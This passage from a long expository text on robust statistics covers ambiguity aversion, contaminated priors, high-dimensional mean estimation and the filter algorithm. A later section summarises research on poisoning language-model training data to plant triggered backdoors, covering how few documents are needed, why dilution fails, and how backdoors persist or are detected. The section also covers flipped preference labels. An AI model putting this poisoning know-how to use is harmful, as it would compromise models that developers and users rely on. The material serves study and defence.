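The proof uses the geometry of concave functions. Certainty independence implies that multiplying an act's utilities by a positive number multiplies its value by the same number, and that adding a constant to them adds the same constant to its value. Uncertainty aversion makes the value a concave function of the utilities. This function is the minimum of the linear functions that touch it from above, and each of those is an expected value under some probability. With losses in place of utilities, the rule evaluates an act by its worst-case expected loss, as in distributionally robust optimisation.

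### Contaminated priors

A Bayesian statistician combines the data with a *prior*, a distribution for the unknown quantity that reflects earlier knowledge. James Berger and Mark Berliner (1986), in *Robust Bayes and Empirical Bayes Analysis with ε-Contaminated Priors*, applied Huber's mixture to the prior:

$$\pi=(1-\varepsilon)\pi_0+\varepsilon q ,$$

where $\pi_0$ is the statistician's best attempt and $q$ allows for its being wrong. One can then report the range of conclusions over all such priors. If the gardener initially gives each climate a probability of one half and allows 10% contamination, the ordinary climate starts between 45% and 55%. After the four sound readings it stands between 92% and 95%, so the choice of prior hardly matters. A wide range would be a reason to think harder about the prior or collect more data.

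Another option is to pick the $q$ that makes the observed data most probable. Suppose $\pi_0$ for the garden's mean temperature is normal, with mean 20 and standard deviation 1, and nine uncontaminated readings average 21. The ordinary Bayesian estimate is 20.5 and the robust one, at $\varepsilon=0.1$, is 20.6. If the readings average 26 instead, the ordinary estimate is 23, a temperature that neither the prior nor the data support. The robust estimate is 26.0, because data so far from $\pi_0$ are evidence that the prior was wrong. That estimate would be a mistake if the readings came from a broken thermometer, because contaminating the prior doesn't protect against false data.

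### Too pessimistic?

Suppose a bet on Ellsberg's urn pays $100 if the ball is black and costs $1 otherwise. The bet is favourable if the urn contains at least one black ball, as it does in 60 of the 61 possible compositions. A person whose set $C$ includes all 61 turns it down (assuming utility proportional to money), because they would lose $1 if the urn had no black balls. Contaminated priors have a similar weakness, since an arbitrary $q$ can put all its probability on one implausible value.

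Defenders of the rule usually reply that the axioms don't require $C$ to contain every possible distribution. It can contain only those the person takes seriously, and someone who puts the probability of black between 30% and 37% shows Ellsberg's preferences but still accepts the bet. Berger and Berliner likewise studied contaminations that keep the prior single-peaked. Restricting the set answers the objection to the rule, but the person still has to choose the set, and the theorem doesn't help with that choice. In *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity* (2005), Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji weight the candidate distributions instead of considering only the worst. But their model needs a probability for each candidate, and someone facing the urn may feel unable to make that kind of judgement.

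### Plans that do not survive the news

The other main objection is that a cautious person's choices can be inconsistent over time. Suppose someone will announce whether the ball is yellow before the bet is settled. Before the announcement, the cautious person prefers "black or yellow" to "red or yellow". If the announcement is "not yellow", the choice is between black and red. Updating every probability distribution in the set gives red a probability between 1/3 and 1, and black a probability between 0 and 2/3. The person now prefers red and abandons the original plan.

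This can cost money. Someone who holds "red or yellow" would pay a dollar to exchange it for "black or yellow". On hearing that the ball is not yellow, they would pay another dollar to change back, leaving them with the original bet and two dollars less. If the ball is yellow, they have paid one dollar for nothing. Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein (2009), in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature: A Critical Assessment*, treat such behaviour as a reason to doubt that preferences like Ellsberg's are rational.

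Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider (2003) reply in *Recursive Multiple-Priors* that plans and later choices agree if the set is *rectangular*, meaning that any probability allowed for the announcement may be combined with any probabilities allowed after it. In the urn example, this allows a two-thirds probability of yellow to be combined with a two-thirds probability of black among the rest, which leaves red with only 1/9, although everyone knows that a third of the balls are red. With the enlarged set, "red or yellow" is worth $33 in advance and "black or yellow" is worth nothing, so the person is now consistent but no longer has Ellsberg's second preference. The same condition matters for decisions over many steps, as in control.

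The person can instead keep to the plan. Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff (2007), in *Updating Preferences with Multiple Priors*, let the updated set depend on the person's plan, so that someone who chose "black or yellow" still prefers black after hearing "not yellow". The later choice then depends on bets that are no longer available, which some decision theorists consider a fault in itself. Huber's test corresponds to keeping the plan, because the gardener fixes the rule before seeing any readings and judges it by its errors over all the samples that could occur.

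## Estimating an average in hundreds of dimensions

Every reading so far has been a single number, and the median deals with most of the problem in that case, but many data sets record hundreds of quantities at once. A health survey, for example, might take 400 measurements from each of 400,000 people to estimate the average of each measurement. We express each measurement in units of its standard deviation and assume that clean measurements are normal and independent. The error is the straight-line distance, in 400 dimensions, between the estimated averages and the true ones. With clean data it would be about $\sqrt{400/400{,}000}=0.03$.

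Suppose a laboratory fault affects 10% of the people and puts each of their measurements exactly one standard deviation above the true average. No single measurement looks odd, because one clean measurement in six is at least that high. The whole record doesn't look odd either, because it lies $\sqrt{400}=20$ from the true centre. A typical clean record is just as far away, since its 400 squared deviations average 1. *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019) uses this kind of example to show why deleting distant points is not enough. The errors of four estimates are as follows.

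| Estimate | Error |
|---|---|
| Mean of the clean records only | 0.03 |
| Mean of all records | 2.0 |
| Median of each measurement | 2.8 |
| Geometric median (the point with the smallest total distance to all records) | 2.2 |

Each of the 400 medians is off by 0.14, the one-dimensional bias floor at 10% contamination, so the total Euclidean error is $0.14\times\sqrt{400}=2.8$. In general the error grows like $\varepsilon\sqrt d$, where $\varepsilon$ is the contaminated fraction and $d$ is the number of dimensions. An error of 0.14 hardly matters to someone reading one measurement at a time. But a health score that adds up all 400 measurements and divides by 20 has standard deviation 1 among clean records, and its estimated average would be off by 2.8.

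Tukey had proposed a better generalisation of the median, the point that lies deepest in the data. Even the most uneven flat cut through this point leaves as large a share of the data as possible on the smaller side. Its error is of order $\varepsilon$ in any number of dimensions. No estimate can improve on that order, because the one-dimensional argument with two indistinguishable centres applies along any line. But finding Tukey's median is NP-hard in general, so nobody expects a fast algorithm to exist. Diakonikolas and Kane describe a related method that takes ordinary medians along a fine grid of directions, but the number of directions grows like $2^d$, and $2^{400}$ has 121 digits. *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (Diakonikolas, Li and colleagues, 2018) quotes Huber's complaint from 1997 that the recent robust methods seemed unusable even for a regression on a table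 of 2,000 by 50 numbers.

### Harmful outliers leave a trace in the variance

Two papers presented in 2016 ended the impasse, one by Lai, Rao and Vempala and the other by Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2019), *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability*. Both rely on the fact that an estimator doesn't need to find every bad record. Bad records scattered in random directions may be impossible to identify, but their effects on the mean largely cancel. They distort the mean substantially only when they shift it in similar directions.

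Suppose a share $\varepsilon$ of bad records moves the mean by $\delta$ in some direction. Along that direction they must lie $\delta/\varepsilon$ from the true centre on average. If the clean records have variance 1 in every direction, the variance of the whole data set along this one is at least

$$(1-\varepsilon)\left(1+\frac{\delta^2}{\varepsilon}\right).$$

In the survey, $\delta=2$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, so the variance is 36.9 in the direction in which all 400 measurements rise together. Each measurement has a variance of 0.99, so checking them one at a time would not reveal the contamination.

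Conversely, if no direction has a variance above $1+\lambda$, the mean is off by at most $\sqrt{\varepsilon(\lambda+\varepsilon)/(1-\varepsilon)}$, whatever the number of dimensions. Standard software can quickly find the direction of greatest variance, which is the leading eigenvector of the covariance matrix (the table of all variances and covariances).

The *filter* of Diakonikolas and his co-authors turns this into an algorithm:

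1. Compute the mean and the covariance matrix of the current points.
2. Find the direction of greatest variance.
3. If the variance there is close enough to 1, report the mean and stop.
4. Otherwise, project every point onto that direction, and look for a distance from the centre beyond which there are far more points than clean data would produce.
5. Delete the points beyond that distance and return to step 1.

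In the survey, one pass is enough. The bad records lie 18 standard deviations from the contaminated mean along the suspicious direction, where there are no clean records. Deleting the bad records brings the error back to 0.03.

### Two measurements

In a two-dimensional example, 100 people have two measurements each. Ninety are clean, with true averages of 0 and standard deviations of 1, and the other ten have the values (2, 2). The figures below are expected values, and a real sample would vary around them. A rule that rejects anything beyond three standard deviations removes none of the ten.

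The mean is (0.2, 0.2), an error of 0.28. The covariance matrix is

$$\begin{pmatrix}1.26&0.36\\0.36&1.26\end{pmatrix},$$

with variance 1.62 along the diagonal where both measurements rise together and 0.90 across it. The theory sets the stopping limit at $1$ plus a constant times $\varepsilon\log(1/\varepsilon)$. With the constant set to 1, the limit is 1.23, so the filter continues.

Along the diagonal, the bad points lie at 2.83 and the contaminated mean at 0.28, a gap of 2.55. In clean data, about one point in 100 would lie more than 2.5 from the mean, but here about 11 do. The filter deletes these points, of which ten are bad and one or two are good. The variance along the diagonal falls to 0.90, the filter stops, and the remaining error is 0.03. Taking the median of each coordinate separately would have left an error of 0.20.

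Bad points at (1, 1) are less conspicuous. They raise the largest variance only to 1.08, so the filter leaves them in, but they move the mean by only 0.14. By the formula above, bad points that keep every variance below 1.23 can move the mean by at most 0.19, whether there are two dimensions or 400.

### What the filter guarantees

Step 4 usually deletes some good points too. Diakonikolas and Kane show that, for a large enough sample and a small enough $\varepsilon$, a suitable distance always exists for which good points make up less than a third of the deletions. The filter therefore deletes fewer than half as many good points as bad ones in total. It must stop eventually because every pass removes at least one point.

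The final error is at most a constant times

$$\varepsilon\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}.$$

This bound holds even against an opponent who inspects the sample and replaces a share $\varepsilon$ of it. The bound doesn't depend on the dimension, although the required number of records, roughly $d/\varepsilon^2$, still grows with it. At 10% contamination the square-root factor is only about 1.5. The factor arises because an opponent who deletes the most extreme good points on one side can shift the mean of the rest by about as much as the bound allows. For Huber contamination, where the opponent only adds points, a later and more elaborate filter removes the factor, leaving an error of order $\varepsilon$.

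Lai, Rao and Vempala use a different method, which first removes very distant points and then finds the half of the directions with the least variance. Removing the distant points leaves a total variance close to $d$, so none of the selected directions can have a variance much above 1, and the ordinary mean is accurate in those directions. The method then repeats the procedure on the other half, and so on. Its error bound has an extra factor of $\sqrt{\log d}$, which is about 2.4 for 400 dimensions.

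The clean data need not be normal. Assuming only that their variance is at most $\sigma^2$ in every direction, a filter with a randomly chosen cut-off achieves an error of order $\sigma\sqrt\varepsilon$, the best possible order under that assumption.

### Experiments on a laptop

Diakonikolas and colleagues tested the filter in 2017, first on artificial data. To estimate a mean, they used 10% contamination, 100 to 400 dimensions and $10d/\varepsilon^2$ points, which is 400,000 points in 400 dimensions. To estimate a covariance matrix, they used 5% contamination and 10 to 100 dimensions. The table describes each method's excess error, which is its error minus that of the ordinary estimate from the clean points alone.

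| Method | Mean | Covariance |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary estimate from all points | grows with dimension | large, grows with dimension |
| Deleting distant points | grows with dimension | large, grows with dimension |
| RANSAC (fitting many random subsets and keeping the best fit) | grows with dimension | large, grows with dimension |
| Geometric median | grows with dimension | not tested |
| Lai, Rao and Vempala | much smaller | 0.1 to 2 |
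| Filter | almost zero | about 0.0001 in high dimensions |

These results depended on tuning. A direct implementation of the 2016 algorithm often removed no outliers at all, because its theoretical thresholds were too cautious. The improved version adjusts the thresholds until it discards between 0.5 and 1.5 times the contaminated share of the data, so the user has to know that share. The experimenters also chose the contamination themselves. They tried several kinds and got similar results, but a test against someone trying to defeat the filter would be stronger evidence.

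They also tested the filter on real data from a well-known 2008 genetic study. John Novembre and his colleagues had reduced the genotypes of 1,387 Europeans to the two directions of greatest variation, and plotting people along those directions gave a recognisable map of Europe. Diakonikolas and colleagues took a 20-dimensional version of the data, rotated it at random and added artificial points. The map disappeared. Deleting distant points did not bring it back, but the filter recovered most of it. Of the other methods, only that of Lai, Rao and Vempala produced a meaningful picture, which was somewhat more skewed.

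There is no correct covariance matrix to compare with here, so the results can only be judged by how the maps look. The filter also deleted the data of some real people, particularly from Eastern Europe and Turkey. The data included only four people from Turkey, and a small group that differs from the majority in a consistent direction looks just like a set of outliers planted together. Like the patient who really did sleep 4.6 hours longer, these people belonged to the clean distribution. Whether it is acceptable to lose them depends on whether the estimate is meant to describe all of Europe or only its best-sampled part.

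### Resilience

The filter's guarantee depends on how the mean of the clean data responds to deletions. Steinhardt, Charikar and Valiant isolated this property in 2018 and named it *resilience*. A distribution $p$ is resilient with bound $\rho$ if deleting any share $\varepsilon$ of its probability moves the mean by at most $\rho$:

$$\|\mathbb{E}_r[X]-\mathbb{E}_p[X]\|\le\rho\quad\text{for every } r\le\frac{p}{1-\varepsilon}.$$

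For a normal distribution with variance 1 in every direction, the most damaging deletion removes one tail. If $\varepsilon=0.1$, this moves the mean by 0.195 in any number of dimensions. The income example is far from resilient, because deleting the one household in a hundred that earns 3 million halves the mean.

Zhu and colleagues explain why resilience makes estimation possible. If two distributions are within total variation distance $\varepsilon$, deleting a share $\varepsilon$ from either can leave the same distribution, the part they share. If both are resilient, each mean is within $\rho$ of the mean of this common part, so the two means are at most $2\rho$ apart. One can therefore find the resilient distribution closest to the contaminated one and report its mean. That distribution and the clean one are each within $\varepsilon$ of the contaminated distribution, so they are within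 $2\varepsilon$ of each other. At 10% contamination this means allowing for deletions of 20%, which move a normal mean by at most 0.35, so the error is at most 0.70, whereas the separate medians in the survey were off by 2.8.

A finite sample is never close to a continuous distribution in total variation, so Zhu and colleagues compare only the probabilities of half-spaces, which amounts to taking the Kolmogorov distance along every direction. The argument still works, but the search in its current form is impractical in high dimensions. The filter is a fast substitute when the variances are bounded.

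### When every record is slightly wrong

Zhu and colleagues extend resilience to Wasserstein corruption, in which an opponent may move every record as long as the average distance moved is at most $r$. Estimating the mean needs no special method here, because the opponent can shift it by at most $r$ and no estimator can undo a shift that moves every record by the same amount in the same direction.

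Second moments (averages of squares) are harder. If readings have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, moving one in a thousand from near 0 to 100 shifts the readings by only 0.1 on average, but raises their average square from 1 to about 11.

Zhu and colleagues replace deletion, which is no longer the right test, with what they call *friendly* perturbations. Deleting a tail has the same effect on the mean as moving that tail to the new mean. By analogy, a perturbation is friendly for a quantity such as the squared reading if it moves each point's value of that quantity only towards the new average. They prove that two distributions within Wasserstein distance $r$ always have a common midpoint that friendly perturbations of size $r$ can reach from both. As before, it follows that if friendly perturbations hardly change the average square of either distribution, the two average squares must be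 close.

In the example, a friendly perturbation of size 0.1 can pull the stray readings back from 100 and reduce the average square by about 10. A perturbation of the same size changes the average square of a standard normal distribution by at most about a third. The corrupted distribution therefore fails the test that the clean one passes, so the estimator can reject it. For distributions with bounded fourth moments, the resulting error is of order $r^{2/3}$. Under a stronger condition on the moments, Zhu and colleagues also give the first efficient algorithm for this kind of corruption.

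A real data set may have both faults, as when a thermometer has an offset and also shows false readings of 60. In *Robust Distribution Learning with Local and Global Adversarial Corruptions*, Nietert, Goldfeld and Shafiee (2024) let an opponent replace a share $\varepsilon$ of the records and move the rest by $r$ on average. If the variance is at most 1 in every direction, their efficient variant of the filter estimates the mean with an error of order $\sqrt\varepsilon+r$, plus sampling error. The same estimate can be the centre of a Wasserstein ball in distributionally robust optimisation, where outliers would otherwise distort the decision.

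### Weaker opponents and slower computers

Under Huber contamination, some error remains however many records there are. Researchers have recently studied more restricted opponents. In several of these problems the error can shrink towards zero as the number of records grows, but apparently no algorithm can achieve this in a reasonable time.

The evidence mostly comes from the *statistical query* model, in which an algorithm can't see individual records and can only request averages of bounded functions. Each average has limited accuracy, and an accuracy of $\tau$ corresponds to about $1/\tau^2$ records. Many standard methods work this way, and every algorithm of this kind provably needs either an enormous number of requests or extremely high accuracy. Another kind of algorithm could still succeed, so these results strongly suggest impossibility but don't prove it.

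One weaker opponent can only make records disappear. It chooses the probability that each record goes missing, between 0 and $\varepsilon$, based on the record's value. A thermometer that fails on half of all very cold days fits this model with $\varepsilon=0.5$, but one that never works below zero would need $\varepsilon=1$. With $\varepsilon=0.5$ the opponent can change the density of the recorded values by at most a factor of 2. The densities of two normal distributions with standard deviation 1 and means $\delta$ apart differ by a factor $e^{\delta s}$ at a distance $s$ from their midpoint. We can therefore use values further out than $(\log 2)/\delta$ to tell which mean is the true one. This distance is 1.4 standard deviations for means 0.5 apart, but 6.9 for means 0.1 apart, and clean data almost never fall that far out.

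Verchand, Pensia and colleagues (2026) show in *High-dimensional estimation with missing data* that, leaving out constants, an error of $\rho$ requires about $d\,e^{1/\rho^2}$ records with unlimited computing time, and about $d^{1/\rho^2}$ for efficient algorithms of the usual kinds. With 100 dimensions and $\rho=0.5$, these come to about 5,500 and 100 million records. Diakonikolas, Kane and Pittas (2026), in *High-Dimensional Gaussian Mean Estimation under Realizable Contamination*, reach a similar conclusion and give an algorithm that works even when more than half of the records may be missing. For linear regression with missing records, however, Verchand and colleagues found a simple, fast method that nearly attains the statistical limit.

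The results are less encouraging for regression with clean inputs and corrupted responses. A corrupted response distorts the estimated slope less when the input is large, just as moving a point on a line tilts the line less when the point is far from the pivot. Using only data points with large inputs therefore makes the error vanish as the data grow, even at a constant $\varepsilon$. *Robust Regression with Adaptive Contamination in Response* (Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues, 2026) proves this and reports that an earlier proof to the contrary was wrong. The method is easy to run with one input. With many inputs it requires a search over all directions, and statistical query bounds suggest that no efficient algorithm can get below an error of order $\varepsilon$. The statistical gain is also modest, because the error shrinks only with the square root of a logarithm.

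If the corruption is also independent of the inputs, estimation can still work when most of the responses are wrong. Suppose a share $\alpha$ of them is exactly right, and let $d$ be the number of inputs. Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Computation Tradeoffs for Noiseless Linear Regression with Oblivious Contamination*, compare the $d/\alpha$ records that suffice in principle with the $d/\alpha^2$ that known efficient algorithms need. For $d=100$ and $\alpha=0.01$, these are 10,000 and a million records. Their lower bound for efficient algorithms, about $\sqrt d/\alpha^2$ (here 100,000), indicates that such algorithms cannot avoid the factor $1/\alpha^2$, but leaves open how the number of records they need must grow with $d$.

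### Not knowing the share

An efficient algorithm can estimate the mean about as well without knowing $\varepsilon$ as with it. Stating how accurate the estimate is turns out to be much harder. Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Robust Confidence Sets in High Dimensions*, studied regions that must contain the true mean with a given probability under Huber contamination, when the analyst knows only that $\varepsilon$ is at most 5%. Leaving out constants, the smallest possible diameters are

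$$\sqrt{\frac dn}+\varepsilon\ \text{ if } \varepsilon \text{ is known,}\qquad \frac1{\sqrt{\log(n/d)}}+\frac1{\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}}\ \text{ if it is not.}$$

Suppose all 400,000 survey records are clean. An analyst who knows this can report a region with a diameter of about 0.03, while one who doesn't know it needs a diameter of about 0.38. Halving that larger diameter would take a trillion records per dimension, because contamination can make data centred on one point look like clean data centred on another. The two can be told apart only in the far tails, which a sample of realistic size rarely reaches.

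Computing the smallest region is also impractical. The efficient version by Diakonikolas and colleagues needs a number of records that grows like a power of $d$, and the exponent must grow as the region shrinks. They show that no statistical query algorithm can avoid this.

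## Poisoned documents and false preference labels in language models

The training text of a large language model may contain a few hundred bad documents among hundreds of millions, a far smaller share than the one bad record in ten in the health survey. That share would barely move any of the robust estimates described so far. A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next *token* (a word or part of a word), mostly on text from the public web. Anyone can publish on the web, so an attacker can add to the training data without access to the developer's computers. The attacker usually aims to create a *backdoor*, a behaviour that stays hidden until a particular phrase, the *trigger*, appears in the model's input.

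Researchers used to measure such attacks by the share of the data that the attacker controls. Larger models train on more text, so if an attack needed a fixed share, it would require more poisoned documents and become less practical as models grew. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether attacks do need a fixed share. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network), on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each model's training text to teach it to produce gibberish after the trigger.

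A backdoor counted as successful if the trigger raised the *perplexity* of the model's output by more than 50. Perplexity is higher the less predictable a text is, and equals 50 if every token is a random pick from 50 equally likely ones. With 250 documents the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, while 100 documents were not enough. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. That is 0.0035% of the usual training text for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% of the text for the largest model, which trained on over 20 times as much clean data.

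In fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples, the number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, between 50 and 90 poisoned examples made a language-switching backdoor work more than 80% of the time, whether the whole set had 1,000 examples or 100,000. But changing the learning rate, which sets how strongly each example alters the model, moved the number needed from 20 to 90.

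Further training on clean data weakened the backdoors. Their effect faded slowly in continued pretraining, and in fine-tuning enough clean examples brought it close to zero. Examples that taught the opposite of the planted behaviour worked much faster, and about 100 of them cut the success rate on GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30%. But a defender can write such examples only after learning what the attacker planted.

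### Average error and triggered error

These results may not conflict with robust statistics, though they seem to. Its guarantees that a tiny share of contaminated data does little damage usually concern the average error over the clean distribution. *LARP* (Minchev, Dimitrov and Konstantinov, 2025), for example, defines a classifier's risk as the probability of a mistake on a new clean example.

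A short derivation shows how strong such a guarantee can be. Let $L_P(f)$ be the average loss of a model $f$ on the clean distribution $P$, with each loss between 0 and 1, and let $Q=(1-\varepsilon)P+\varepsilon H$ be the training distribution. Suppose $f$ has the lowest possible loss on $Q$, and let $f^*$ be the best model for $P$. Then

$$(1-\varepsilon)L_P(f)\le L_Q(f)\le L_Q(f^*)\le(1-\varepsilon)L_P(f^*)+\varepsilon,$$

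and therefore

$$L_P(f)\le L_P(f^*)+\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}.$$

Now suppose the training text has 250 million clean documents and 250 poisoned ones. The guarantee is then that poisoning raises the average error by at most about one in a million. Suppose also that the trigger occurs in one clean document in 50 million, so 5 clean documents contain it. A model that is wrong on every input with the trigger and right on all others has an average error of one in 50 million, which is fifty times smaller than the guarantee allows. A test on 10,000 ordinary inputs would have only a 0.02% chance of including the trigger.

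Among the training documents that contain the trigger, 250 out of 255 are poisoned. If $q$ is the frequency of the trigger in clean text, the poisoned share of these documents is

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{\varepsilon+(1-\varepsilon)q},$$

or 98% here, far above any breakdown point. Ten times as much clean text would add only 45 more clean documents with the trigger, and 83% would still be poisoned. If the trigger never occurs in clean text, the share is 100% however much clean text there is. This explains why dilution hardly helps, but not why 250 documents suffice and 100 do not, which depends on how quickly the model learns.

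Besides contaminating the training data, the attacker shifts the target distribution by supplying the trigger when the model is used. The total variation distance between ordinary and triggered inputs is close to 1. Methods that protect an average, such as the filter for high-dimensional means, do not address this shift.

In *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, Seddik and Seddik (2026) solved a small model of this effect exactly. Their classifier separates two normal clusters, and the attacker adds a trigger of adjustable strength to a share $\pi$ of one cluster and relabels those points. Poisoning changes the accuracy on clean inputs only in proportion to $\pi^2$. An attacker who cuts the share by a factor of 100 needs a trigger ten times as strong if the classifier is linear, but only about three times as strong if it can learn a feature that detects the trigger. Seddik and Seddik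 offer this as a mechanism consistent with the near-constant number of documents, but they do not derive that number, because their model contains only a share and the required trigger strength still rises as the share falls. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026) finds a similar separation in high dimensions, where clean accuracy and the attack's success depend on different quantities.

### Replications and defences

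Later experiments support counting poisoned examples rather than measuring their share of the data, but the number needed varies widely. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 fine-tuning runs on a model with 4 billion parameters. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples produced a backdoor that worked at least 90% of the time, even when almost half the data was poisoned. Success became common from about 1,000 examples. These runs are a weaker test of whether the amount of clean data matters, because it varied only fourfold, compared with a hundredfold in the experiments by Souly and colleagues.

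Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining survives the realistic later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted a more complex behaviour by poisoning 0.1% of the pretraining text. The behaviour survived later training on clean data, more strongly in larger models (up to 4 billion parameters), and did not lower scores on clean benchmarks. Other results are mixed. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes an earlier study in which three of four planted behaviours persisted when the same share of text was poisoned. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), however, training on clean human preferences switched off a backdoor planted during earlier fine-tuning.

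The figure of 250 documents applies to a narrow case. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that producing gibberish is a much simpler behaviour than leaking data, and that a 13-billion-parameter model is much smaller than the leading ones. It is still unclear whether more complex behaviours need more documents at that scale.

Defenders can look for a backdoor in the finished model. One scanner, Trigger-in-the-Haystack, generates text from the model without a prompt, in the hope that it will reproduce memorised poisoned data. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tried this on a model with a backdoor tied to a topic, and only 1 of 512 generated texts was related to that topic. The model's internal activity gives a clearer signal if the trigger is already known, but defenders usually don't know it.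 *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports near-perfect separation of triggered prompts from others in models with 1 and 8 billion parameters, and suppressing some of the internal features involved also suppressed the behaviour.

*ToxScreen* (2026), a benchmark for detecting poisoned models, assumes that the defender knows what the attacker wants to achieve. Some of its poisoned models had unusual scores on tests of truthfulness, so a backdoor can change ordinary behaviour. Such side effects could give a defender a reason to investigate, but Hu and colleagues found nothing comparable in the models they trained on the benchmarks they used for testing.

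### Random errors in human preferences

Developers also train language models on human judgements. A rater sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. From many such choices a *reward model* learns to score answers, and the developer then trains the language model to produce answers with high scores. Under the usual assumption, called the Bradley–Terry model, a rater prefers answer A to answer B with probability

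$$p=\sigma(r_A-r_B),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}},$$

where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the true scores. The contaminated version is

$$(1-\varepsilon)P+\varepsilon P_{\text{flip}},\qquad \varepsilon<\tfrac12,$$

where $P$ is the distribution of correctly labelled pairs and $P_{\text{flip}}$ a distribution of pairs with the labels swapped. This is Huber contamination with a restricted $H$, since a bad record can only be a real pair with the wrong winner.

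Random swaps shrink the difference between the learned scores without changing their order. If the swaps are random, A wins with probability $\varepsilon+(1-2\varepsilon)p$. Suppose 80% of careful raters prefer A ($p=0.8$) and 20% of all labels are swapped ($\varepsilon=0.2$). A then wins 68% of the time, and the difference in learned scores falls from $\log 4=1.39$ to $\log(0.68/0.32)=0.75$.

*Aligning to Illusions* (2026) found this pattern after randomly swapping labels in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's widely used collection of human preferences. Swapping 10% of them lowered a reward model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, which a quality check could easily miss. The average score difference halved when 16% of the labels were swapped for one model and 33% for a larger one. With purely random labels, the scores still ranked answers by length, so a model can acquire a preference that no rater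 expressed.

### A training method that discounts improbable labels

Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025), in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, brought Hampel's descending influence to this problem. They start from direct preference optimisation (DPO), which omits the reward model and trains the language model on the pairs directly. Let $\pi(y)$ be the probability that the model gives to an answer $y$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ the probability before this training. The model's agreement with a label is

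$$g=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_{\text{win}})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{win}})}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_{\text{lose}})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{lose}})},$$

with $\beta$ a positive constant. DPO minimises the average of $-\log\sigma(g)$, which gives each pair a weight of $\sigma(-g)$ in training. The weight approaches 1 for labels that contradict the model most strongly. As with the Huber loss, it is bounded but never declines.

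Their method, Hölder-DPO, multiplies a pair's influence by $\sigma(g)^\gamma$. With $\gamma=2$, the value used in most of their experiments, the weights are as follows.

| Agreement $g$ with the label | −4 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.02 |
| Hölder-DPO | 0.0003 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.02 |

Fujisawa and colleagues prove that a swapped pair's influence tends to zero as its label becomes less plausible to a model trained on clean data. DPO and four of its variants, including two with robustness guarantees, lack this property. The proof assumes that gradients are bounded and change smoothly, and an influence function describes only the effect of a small contaminated share. For larger shares, Fujisawa and colleagues assume that the model can represent the clean preferences exactly and that it would then give swapped labels almost no probability.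 The second assumption is doubtful for close comparisons, where $g$ is near 0 and a wrong label gets almost the maximum weight.

The same assumptions let them estimate $\varepsilon$ and flag suspicious pairs without any verified labels. In a test on film reviews, they randomly swapped 10% to 40% of 10,000 training labels, and the quality of the model's output fell only slightly. When 40% of the labels were swapped, the method estimated only 24%, but 93% of the pairs it flagged had been swapped. They also swapped 40% of the labels in a set of multilingual conversations and had GPT-4 judge the results. A model with 8 billion parameters won 63% of the comparisons after Hölder-DPO and 58% after DPO. With 12 billion parameters, the figures were 65% and 60%.

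Hölder-DPO estimated that about 25% of the original HH-RLHF labels were contaminated. Removing the flagged pairs improved every training method tested, and ordinary DPO on the cleaned data did better than Hölder-DPO on the full set. *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) likewise found that a reward model trained only on reliable pairs from HH-RLHF led to better results than one trained on the full set.

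### Errors that raters share

In the tests with known errors, the experimenters had swapped labels at random, but real disagreement is less evenly spread. Many of the pairs that Hölder-DPO flagged in HH-RLHF involved harmful requests that a model should refuse, and often both answers complied, so neither was a good choice. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of the labels in HH-RLHF are wrong and notes that disagreement is more common on complex or ambiguous prompts. Without true labels, nobody can tell whether 25% or 39% is closer to the actual share.

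A mistake that most raters share does more damage than the same number of random mistakes. Suppose a short answer is correct, a long one is wrong, and 60% of raters choose the long one because its length impresses them. Collecting more ratings will not correct this, just as more readings would not have removed the systematic error from Newcomb's light measurements. The reward model will score the wrong answer $\log 1.5=0.41$ higher than the correct one. If one pair in twenty is like this and all other labels are right, only 3% of the labels are wrong, far fewer than in the experiments with random swaps. But wrong labels are the majority on those pairs, as poisoned documents are the majority of documents that contain a trigger. A method that discounts improbable labels may then discount the correct labels from the other 40% of raters.

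Deliberate errors can be concentrated in the same way. *SAFER* (2025) cites 2024 research in which poisoning 0.5% of the preference data was enough to plant a backdoor, and other work in which models were manipulated by flipping 0.3% of the labels, selected for their effect. To counter an unintentional bias, such as a preference for long answers, a developer needs some labels from people who do not share it, such as specialists who check the facts.

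## Ordering stock when demand may differ from the past

A shop has to order umbrellas for the autumn before it knows how many customers will want one. Even if its sales records are all correct, the order may turn out badly, because demand this autumn may follow a different distribution from last autumn's. Cleaning the records would not help with this kind of shift.

Let $D$ be the demand and $x$ the order. Each unsold umbrella costs the shop $h$ and each missed sale costs $b$, so the total cost is

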